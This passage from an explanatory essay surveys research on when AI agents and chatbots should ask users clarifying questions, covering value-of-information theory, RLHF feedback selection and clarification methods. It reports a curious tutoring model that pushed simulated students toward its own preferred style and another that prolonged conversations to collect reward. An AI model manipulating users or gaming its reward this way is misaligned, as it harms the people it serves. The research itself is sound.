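Jeon and Van Roy prove that this failure can be permanent. In their bandit alignment problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among N options, each of which produces a 1 or a 0 with some unknown probability. For each option, the human has a preference θ between 0 and 1, which the agent doesn't know. The reward is θ when the option produces a 1 and 1 − θ when it produces a 0, but the agent never sees this reward. The agent can instead use a turn to ask the human about one option. Asking gives a reward of −1, and the human answers "yes" with probability θ and "no" otherwise.

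A Thompson sampler in this problem learns how often each option produces a 1 but never learns whether the human likes that. Its average reward therefore stays at 1/2 forever. (The paper says that it goes on choosing among the options evenly. That is right for two options, but with more it comes to favour those that nearly always produce the same result. The average reward is the same.)

Jeon and Van Roy also consider agents that gather as much information as they can, then stop and use it. They compare this to how companies train AI models before releasing them. However long the agent gathers information, it may fail to identify the best option, and it then loses reward at every later step.

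### Information-directed sampling

The method that succeeds in this problem is information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2014. At each step, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions to minimize

(expected shortfall)² / (expected information gain).

The shortfall is how much less reward the agent gets on this step than it would get from the best action for the true θ. An action with a shortfall can still be a good choice if the agent learns enough from it, but if the agent learns nothing, the action is a good choice only when the shortfall is almost zero.

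When the robot with daily deliveries is 60% confident, driving to the house without asking has an expected shortfall of 0.4 and yields no information. Asking first has a shortfall of 0.5 and yields 0.97 bits, so its ratio of squared shortfall to information is about 0.26. No mixture of the two has a lower ratio, so the robot asks.

At 96% confidence, driving to the house has a shortfall of only 0.04. The ratio is now lowest if the robot asks with a probability of about 9% each morning. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would never ask at this point, so information-directed sampling keeps the robot asking for longer. This lowers its expected total reward slightly, from 9.6 to 9.55, if its confidence is justified, but raises the total from 8 to about 8.7 if such robots are right only 80% of the time. The small loss seems worth accepting for some protection against overconfidence.

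However, the method still partly has the problem with colours, because Jeon and Van Roy's version counts information about everything the agent doesn't know. If the 60% robot could also ask about the user's favourite colour for 0.5, it would ask that first 42% of the time.

In the bandit alignment problem, Jeon and Van Roy prove that the total shortfall of information-directed sampling over T steps grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so its average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. In their simulations with 16 options, the total grew more slowly than this bound, roughly as √T. Agents that explored first still hadn't found the best option in many of the problems after trying every action 100 or 500 times.

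These results concern an agent that tries to maximize its average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent should never rule out asking again. The parcel robot discounts future reward, so it can be right to stop asking.

### Choosing which comparisons to show people

Other researchers have left the agent's goal unchanged and worked on choosing good questions. Chajewska and colleagues built a program to advise pregnant women on whether to have prenatal testing. The tests slightly raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right advice depends on how a woman feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The program started with a prior based on other women's preferences, then repeatedly asked the question with the highest one-step value of information. It stopped when the expected loss from its current advice fell below a set level.

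They tested the program on the preferences of 51 women. The model had 108 possible outcomes, but the program needed only two to four questions on average with a loose stopping level and six to nine with a strict one. It usually overestimated the loss from its advice, so it tended not to stop too early. Its questions were fairly easy to answer because they mostly avoided choices between options the woman valued almost equally. The program achieved these results by valuing questions for their effect on the decision, with no bonus for information.

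Developers of language models collect preferences on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Comparisons are expensive, so developers benefit from choosing informative ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists the usual criteria, which include the variance of the predicted difference in reward and the expected information gain. Another approach changes what the language model writes. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most recent methods add a bonus to the training objective so that the responses cover a wider range.

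*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest savings in human feedback. Its program generates sixteen responses to each prompt and uses 100 small networks to predict which response in each pair people would choose. It then asks for a comparison of the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence, it chose the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

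With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons. A large reward model judged the pairs in place of people. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the reduction, because the method also updates the language model continuously as comparisons arrive, while ordinary RLHF collects them all first.

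A comparison can be useful for training even when its outcome is fairly predictable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing pairs from the responses of 30 language models, with another language model as the judge. Two new methods looked for pairs in which one response was probably much better than the other, since a clear contrast is good training material. They did better than a method that picked the pair whose outcome was most uncertain, and training with them needed as little as one sixth of the usual annotations.

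Other results are less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method that selects comparisons by uncertainty and then by the predicted difference in reward. The method had trouble beating random choice with the same number of comparisons. Gleave's earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no advantage over random choice when it measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward models. This disagreement was only weakly related to the models' actual errors, so a curious agent relying on it would ask about the wrong comparisons. Gleave suspected that the models were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

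In all of this work, the training program chooses the questions, and the language model that people eventually use may have no reason to ask any. If developers freeze what the model has learned about preferences, it is in the same position as the frozen parcel robot, no matter how well the comparisons were chosen.

### Curiosity about the person in a conversation

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, gave a language model a bonus for learning about the user during a conversation. The model taught simulated students, some of whom preferred stories and others hands-on activities. The ordinary reward came at the end of the conversation and did not depend on this preference. After every turn, a separate model estimated the probability of each type of student, and the teaching model received a bonus based on that estimate, weighted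 by λ = 9.

The researchers tried several bonuses. Another language model then compared the resulting conversations with those of a teacher trained without a bonus. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each curious teacher won:

| The bonus pays for | Adapting to students who like stories | Adapting to students who like activities | Overall quality of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
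| A rise in the true type's probability | 94 | 56.5 | 40.25 |
| A rise in the logarithm of that probability | 94.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| The true type's probability at each turn | 66.5 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Information gain | 66.5 | 81.5 | 33 |
| Certainty about either type | 0.5 | 96 | 64.75 |

Most of the curious teachers adapted better, but only two had better conversations overall, and one of those hardly adapted at all. It earned its bonus when the separate model assigned high probability to one student type, even if it was the wrong one, so it pushed every student towards hands-on activities. When one student said they loved stories and games, the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning too and proposed an experiment, and the student went along. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior".

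The example supports the objection that a curious agent may influence people in order to learn about them. A person who goes along with suggestions is easier to predict than one who makes up their own mind. Rewarding the agent only for the probability of the true type removes most of this incentive, but it requires the designers to know the true type, which they do for simulated students they wrote themselves but not for real students.

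Bonuses that reward the agent at every turn for what it already knows cause a different problem. The teacher that received the true type's probability as a reward at each turn learned to prolong its conversations, because each extra turn brought another reward. Rewarding only increases in that probability stopped this.

Wan and colleagues also cite a theorem that bonuses of the form γφ(b′) − φ(b) leave the best policy unchanged, where φ is any measure of how much the agent knows and γ is the discount factor. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and φ is the number of bits the parcel robot has learned about the user's favourite colour. Asking about the colour raises φ from 0 to 3.32, which earns an immediate bonus of 0.9 × 3.32, or about 2.99. Every later step then subtracts 0.1 × 3.32, and these deductions also have a discounted total of 2.99, so the robot's net bonus for asking is zero.

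Such a bonus can therefore help an agent learn during training that questions lead to more reward later, without making it ask needless ones. For the same reason, it can't make a perfect planner ask more than before, so it doesn't protect against a bad prior. The bonus also cancels out only if there are later steps that take it back. In a conversation that ends, the rises in probability add up to the total rise from start to finish. Unless the designers subtract this total at the end, the teacher gets extra reward for identifying the student, even if it never uses the knowledge.

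In a second task, about recommending exercise, Wan and colleagues gave simulated users 20 attributes, but only five affected which recommendation was right. They defined a user's type as the recommendation that suited that user, so a bonus for identifying the type would reward questions about injuries but not questions about pets or politics.

### Experiments that do harm

Curiosity becomes more dangerous when an agent learns by acting instead of asking. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) gave simulated robot arms a bonus for reaching situations where several learned reward models predicted different rewards. The robots then needed less human feedback to learn their tasks. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) uses a similar bonus to learn aerobatic manoeuvres from human preferences.

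Such a bonus is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Elsewhere it can be the wrong incentive. The robot in *Inverse Reward Design* avoided lava because it was unsure how bad lava was. That same uncertainty would give a robot with a bonus for disagreement a reason to walk into the lava.

Experiments on people raise similar concerns. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) designed a self-driving car that edges into another driver's lane to see how that driver reacts. In simulations and a user study, the car learned much more about drivers this way than by watching them. But the other driver hasn't agreed to the test and bears part of the risk.

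Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that endless exploration is eventually disastrous. They study asymptotically optimal agents, which in any computable environment eventually do as well as they still can from wherever they have ended up. If no course of action in the real environment gives nearly the maximum reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose every opportunity to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can no longer do anything dangerous can do very little.

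The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gave up on some plan after 50 attempts. In some computable environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but the 51st attempt would have led to maximum reward forever. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every environment can't ignore that one, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later attempt. If the plan has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival falls towards zero. With a 1% risk per attempt, that chance is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

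One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The theorem covers a Thompson sampling agent and two agents that explore for information, one of which Cohen and colleagues had described a year earlier as "distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness". It doesn't cover a robot that can only ask questions from an approved list, or one whose exploration bonus runs out, because such a robot has no guarantee of success and doesn't have to try everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also note that a Bayesian planner may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they consider this reasonable.

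They propose their own agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that Mentee hands over control less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but does have to avoid disasters. A delivery robot built like this would let a human driver try the unfamiliar route.

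### What a bonus can't repair

An agent calculates its information bonus from its own probabilities, so overconfidence shrinks the bonus too. A parcel robot that is 99.99% sure of "home" expects to gain only about 0.0015 bits from a truthful answer. Even with a λ of 1.57, the bonus for asking is about 0.002.

Designers can avoid this problem by making the robot ask at fixed intervals, whatever it believes. Jeon and Van Roy prove that the total loss from asking on a fixed schedule grows in proportion to time, and they reject such schedules for that reason. In practice the loss can be small. If each question reduces the reward by 0.5, asking once every hundred days lowers the average reward by only 0.005 per delivery.

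But the robot must also give the answers enough weight to change its plans. If it assumes each answer is right 80% of the time, one answer of "office" lowers its confidence in "home" only from 99.99% to 99.96%. The user would have to say "office" seven times in a row before the robot changed its destination, which would take nearly two years at one question every hundred days.

An agent can't learn a preference that its prior rules out, however many questions it asks. If the user wants the parcel left with a neighbour, but a curious robot considers only the house and the office, the robot may ask questions at first. It will stop once the answers have made it certain of one of those two places, because it will no longer be curious.

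A bonus is also useless if the robot's model of people makes their answers uninformative. This happens with Carey's robot with the sign error and with the robot whose user might always say the opposite of what they want. In both cases the bonus is λ times zero, so increasing λ won't help.

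## Whether language-model assistants ask when they should

Whether a chatbot asks its users what they want depends a good deal on which part of the conversation its developers scored during training. In standard RLHF, people judge single replies, and developers freeze the resulting reward model before training the language model with it. This procedure can reproduce the conditions of the mean-reward theorem, under which an agent that will receive no more evidence does best by maximizing the mean reward.

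### Where the scored conversation ends

Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Of the people who send this message, 60% mean the original and 40% mean the remake, and nothing in the message shows which. Raters give 1 to an answer about the film they have in mind and 0 to an answer about the other one. They give 0.3 to a reply that asks which film the user means, because it is sensible but doesn't answer the question.

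The reward model that best predicts these scores gives each reply its average score, which is 0.6 for "Gwenn", 0.4 for "Attenborough" and 0.3 for the question. If the scored conversation ends with the first reply, training will produce a language model that answers "Gwenn" to everyone.

Now suppose the developers let the conversation run until the model answers, then score all of it. If the model asks which film the user means, the user tells it, and the model then gives the right answer, which scores 1. The developers subtract 0.1 for the extra exchange.

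| First reply | Score if the conversation ends there | Score if it runs until the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Names Gwenn | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Names Attenborough | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asks which film | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Asking is the worst reply in one column and the best in the other, even though the users and their wishes are the same in both.

The assistant has no incentive to ask because the conversation is scored before the user can reply, not because the reward model is frozen. A frozen reward model can take the user's words "the 1994 one" as input and give Attenborough a score of 1, so its estimate of what this user wants can change while its weights stay fixed. A longer conversation wouldn't help if the reward model ignored the reply, because Gwenn would still score 0.6 at the end and asking would only have subtracted 0.1.

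Raters can also supply the missing incentive. If they foresee what asking a question will lead to and score the question 0.9, a model trained on single replies will learn to ask. This resembles Arbital's second remedy, in which an agent learns what people think of its methods. But the raters have to judge how useful the user's answer would be without seeing what the model does with it.

### Training on longer conversations

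Several methods score a question by what follows it. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues had one language model question another, which played a person with hidden preferences. A third model, which knew those preferences, wrote an ideal response to the person's request. Questions scored higher when their answers made that ideal response more probable. The researchers repeatedly retrained the questioner on its best questions, using 25,500 combinations of persona and task. After two rounds, a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

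In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that models guess at one meaning because raters judge a reply only by the conversation before it. Their method instead labels a reply by the outcomes of later turns. For a question that different people interpret differently, it simulates each person's reply to a clarifying question, generates the model's next answer, and checks that answer against what the person wanted.

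Compared with ordinary labels, this method improved the match between the model's answers and the range of answers people wanted by 5% on F1, a standard measure. It can also teach a model to answer directly when a question is unnecessary, and it improved the accuracy of the choice between asking and answering by 3%. These gains are small, but they come from changing how much of the later conversation the labels take into account.

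*CollabLLM* (2025), by Wu, Galley and colleagues, goes further by having a simulated user continue the conversation for several turns after each possible reply. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations, given the user's overall goal. The researchers train the model to give replies with higher rewards. Their model did 18.5% better on average than the baselines on tasks such as writing a document together. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The human study matters because a model could easily learn to ask questions that suit a simulated user but irritate real people.

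All three methods teach the model a habit during training, so it behaves much the same way with a user who is in a hurry as with one who doesn't mind answering ten questions.

### Working out what a question is worth during the conversation

An assistant can instead estimate the value of a question when the need arises. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, REVOIR, that does this with an ordinary language model and no extra training. The method treats the conversation as an assistance game in which θ describes the user's intent in words. The shared reward is the quality of the result minus the user's burden of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong thing.

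Nobody can list every possible intention or solve the game exactly, so REVOIR approximates each part of the calculation with a call to the language model. In the version for answering questions, it goes through these steps before each reply:

1. The language model proposes five things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation so far. REVOIR turns the ratings into probabilities.
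2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each of the five meanings. The average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of answering now.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and scores that.
4. REVOIR averages the new scores, subtracts the burden of the exchange, and asks the best question only if the result beats the value of answering now.

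In symbols, with wₙ for the probability of meaning θₙ and bₙ for the probabilities after the simulated reply of a user who means θₙ, REVOIR asks when

Σₙ wₙ [V(answer, bₙ) − cₙ] > V(answer, b).

Here b is the current set of probabilities and cₙ is the burden of the question and its reply. For the film question, answering now is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 1 − c, so REVOIR asks the question if c is below 0.4. The parcel robot outside the restaurant followed the same rule.

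The paper's appendix proves a version of Good's theorem for this setting, along with the converse that information is worth nothing to an assistant whose answer doesn't depend on its beliefs. It also covers an assistant that handles clear requests badly. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that once the user has replied, each draft has at least a 70% chance of being as good as possible. With a single draft, a free question is sure to raise the expected score if ideal use of the reply would add more than 0.3. With five drafts to choose from, the required gain falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. So a model may have little reason to ask partly because it would make little use of the reply.

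If REVOIR's measure of the quality of the result is replaced with the logarithm of the probability assigned to the user's real intention, the method seeks information for its own sake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compare REVOIR with this variant in their experiments, which allows an unusually clean comparison between the value of information and expected information gain.

### Household tasks

One test, called ADAPT, has the assistant prepare meals in a text simulation with over 230 objects. The simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and the score is the percentage of them that the assistant satisfies. The table shows results for users whose preferences did not appear in any training data or examples:

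| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary prompting | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO, by Patel and colleagues, is a training method designed for this task. A model attempts the task, sees what an informed teacher would have done, and works out which question would have revealed the missing preference. REVOIR with examples asked about a fifth as many questions as Reflection-DPO, and the share of preferences it satisfied was 13 percentage points higher. For users whose preferences were among the examples, it satisfied 58.8% of preferences, compared with 44.1% for Reflection-DPO.

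The rule for when to ask explains only part of REVOIR's performance. The best version keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version uses the same rule and also asks roughly two questions, but it keeps probabilities for complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting. Adding examples of other users, which in effect gives the assistant a better prior, raised the best version's score by 6.5 points without more questions.

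REVOIR stopped after two questions even though each one lowered its score by only 0.0005. A question that raised satisfaction by one percentage point would have added twenty times as much as it subtracted, but REVOIR didn't expect any one question to help that much. It looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a series of questions that would help together, like the short-sighted program in Boutilier's example. Unlike the systems it was compared with, it also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it couldn't wait to see whether an apple had worms before asking what to do about it.

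### Ambiguous questions

The other test uses CondAmbigQA, a collection of 2,000 ambiguous questions like the one about Santa. One language model plays a user with a single meaning in mind, and another scores the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. The assistant can ask the user questions without penalty as long as both sides keep their messages within a word limit.

With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-seeking variant was slightly more accurate than REVOIR when the first answer ended the conversation. A simpler rule, which asks until the remaining uncertainty falls below a threshold, was nearly as accurate. Both methods, however, asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. The extra questions reduced uncertainty about what the user meant but had little or no effect on the answer.

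With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495 on average. REVOIR asked 1.9 questions and scored 0.537 with its smallest word allowance, and asked 5.6 and scored 0.553 with its largest. Even a model that had seen the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619. REVOIR's first two questions therefore closed about a third of the gap between the immediate answer and the rephrased correct one, and the next three or four added little. If each question were as bad for the user as a 0.022 drop in score, answering immediately would be as good as using REVOIR with its smallest allowance.

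Training a model to ask for clarification could even hurt its performance. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted Reflection-DPO to these questions, it asked two or three per conversation and scored about 0.45, lower than the same model scored without asking anything. They suspect the training rewarded questions that made a reference answer more probable, which may have had little to do with writing a good answer.

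They also tested models that decide for themselves when to ask, using ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was above "low", and its answers didn't improve steadily with more effort. Other reasoning models behaved similarly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the models spend the extra reasoning on composing an answer instead of considering whether they need to ask. Models might learn this habit from training on problems with one checkable answer and no user to consult, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

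### When the user can correct the answer

In most chats, a dissatisfied user can reply to the model's answer. Extending the film example by one turn to allow this reverses the incentive again. Suppose a correction is as much trouble as a clarifying question, so it also subtracts 0.1. Asking first still scores 0.9. Naming Gwenn straight away scores 1 with the 60% of users who mean the original and 0.9 with the others, who have to correct it, for an average of 0.96. Naming Gwenn scores higher because only 40% of users have to make a correction, whereas every user would have to answer a question.

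If p is the probability that the best guess is right, asking first is better only when

burden of a question < (1 − p) × burden of a correction.

Asking about the film would be worthwhile only if a correction were at least two and a half times as much trouble as a question. A correction could easily be that much trouble if the assistant were deleting files instead.

REVOIR includes the possibility of corrections in its estimate of what answering now is worth. The next table gives the average number of questions per conversation with Llama-3.1-8B when the answer was final, and the number of questions and corrections together when the user could object:

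| Method | Answer is final | User can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word allowance | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, largest word allowance | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Information-seeking variant, largest allowance | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 5.1 |

REVOIR's total fell at every allowance except the smallest, where it asked roughly one fewer question but received more than one correction. The totals for all the other methods rose. This pattern doesn't hold for every language model. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions under nearly every method when it expected corrections, so its default behavior may already suit such conversations.

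An assistant can sometimes avoid both questions and corrections by covering every meaning in one reply. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did this with the film question, listing the actors from several versions, including television productions. When it had more than minimal reasoning effort, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that could ask. It helped that the scoring didn't penalize length, but a list of names is often a good reply. This approach works because listing names takes little effort, and it fails when only one option can be acted on, as when a courier has one parcel and two possible addresses.

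Corrections also depend on the user noticing the mistake. Someone who wants to know about the 1994 film and reads only "Edmund Gwenn" may well believe it. In this example, asking first is again the better policy if users miss more than one in six wrong answers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used simulated users throughout, but had nine people check some of the conversations. People agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. The simulated user was stricter than they were. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, although 6 of those 10 conflicted with the meaning the user was supposed to have in mind. Real users might therefore object less often than the simulated ones did, and might sometimes accept answers they should reject.

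REVOIR handled unhelpful replies such as "Just go with your best guess" well, even though its internal model of the user didn't include such replies. But it needs much more computation than ReAct. With Llama-3.1-8B, it processed 10,600 to 21,500 tokens (pieces of text) per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested only small or older models, so we don't know how much a current frontier model would gain from the same calculation.

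### Coding agents in daily use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 interactive sessions between users and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

The most common reasons for Claude to stop itself were:

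| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The choices, clarifications and approvals make up 59% of stops, and all concern what the user wants. Another 33% concern facts or access that Claude lacks. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, so the shares are approximate.

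We would expect an agent that values information to ask more questions on harder tasks, because they leave more decisions open. But a trained habit could produce the same pattern, and Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the numbers. To tell whether Claude asks when it should, we would need to know how often an answer changed what it did next, and how often it went ahead without asking when an answer would have led it to act differently. Some user interruptions may be cases of the second kind, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

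Users' behaviour fits the calculation about corrections. By default, Claude Code requires approval for each action. New users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They move from giving permission beforehand to correcting afterwards, which saves effort when mistakes are easy to undo.

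Most mistakes by language-model agents can probably be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that learned from the other 99.2% to act first and accept corrections later would have the wrong habit for the irreversible actions. No fixed rate of asking suits both kinds of action, so the agent has to work out whether an action can be undone before taking it.

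The data come from one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026, mostly in software engineering. Later models may ask more or less often.

### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version addressed the risk that an agent misunderstands its task, for example by deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This instruction is close to the condition in Good's theorem that a question is worth asking only if some answer would change the action.

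OpenAI published a reorganized version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly need to use judgement in situations that their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the new text, a model should cover all the plausible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. It can use what it knows from earlier conversations, but shouldn't generalize too far from them or override the details of the present request.

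The new version also says that a model should not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An agent that maximizes expected reward does not make this distinction. The parcel robot that is 96% sure of "home" drives there because asking would lower its expected reward, whether its confidence came from the user's instructions or from its own guesswork. The Model Spec gives a model a reason, respect for the user's authority, to leave some choices to the user even when it can predict them well. Calculating the value of information would not produce this reason unless the reward already included that respect.

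OpenAI's Model Spec leaves open how confident a model should be before it acts without asking. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
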